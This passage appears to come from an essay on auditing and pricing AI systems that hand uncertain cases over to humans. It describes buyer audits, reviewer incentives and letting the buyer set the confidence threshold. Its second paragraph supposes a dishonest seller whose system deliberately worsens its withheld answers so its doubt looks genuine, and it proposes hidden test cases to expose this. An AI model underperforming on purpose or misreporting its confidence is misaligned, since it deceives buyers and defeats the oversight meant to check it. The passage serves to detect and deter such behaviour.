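In a simpler audit, the buyer obtains the answers that the system withheld and compares them with the human decisions. This adds little cost because a human decides the handed-over cases anyway. In the running example, the system would have been right on 81% of the 200 cases that it properly hands over. If the seller handed over everything, the withheld answers would be right about 95% of the time. A sample of 100 cases is usually enough to detect the difference.

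Checking the average confidence of withheld answers would not catch a subtler seller. Adding 40 cases at 99% confidence to the 200 raises the average only to 84%, so the buyer should look most closely at the withheld answers with the highest confidence. A dishonest seller might also deliberately make its withheld answers worse so that its doubt looks real. Including test cases that the seller can't recognise would help to expose this.

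Buyers can make it less profitable to hand over untouched cases by paying for useful work done before the handover, as they already do for Fin's planned handoffs. The buyer could pay most of the fee only when the AI's notes save an employee time. The buyer should still pay the rest for a bare "I don't know", since a system sometimes has nothing useful to add.

Audits need careful reviewers, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if reviewers are paid by accuracy, the payments needed to keep them checking grow without limit as the AI's errors become rare. Suppose checking a case takes 50 cents' worth of effort and always catches an error. A reviewer then needs $5 per correct result to make checking worthwhile if the AI is wrong once in ten cases, and $50 if it is wrong once in a hundred. A buyer might avoid this increase by planting extra errors, so that reviewers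 encounter them more often.

#### Letting the buyer set the threshold

The seller could instead return an answer and a confidence score for every case, at the same price, and let the buyer decide which answers to use. The seller's income would not depend on the threshold, so the seller would have no reason to prefer answers to handovers. To encourage honest scores, the buyer could deduct money for misplaced confidence, using the formula RLCR uses to deduct points in training.

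This suits a buyer that bears the cost of both errors and human work, such as a company that uses AI to check its own invoices. Other buyers may set the threshold too low. The clinic with the bundled price loses $30 whenever it asks a doctor, so it would accept more doubtful results than its patients should want. The insurer could set the threshold itself or pay separately for the doctor's reading.
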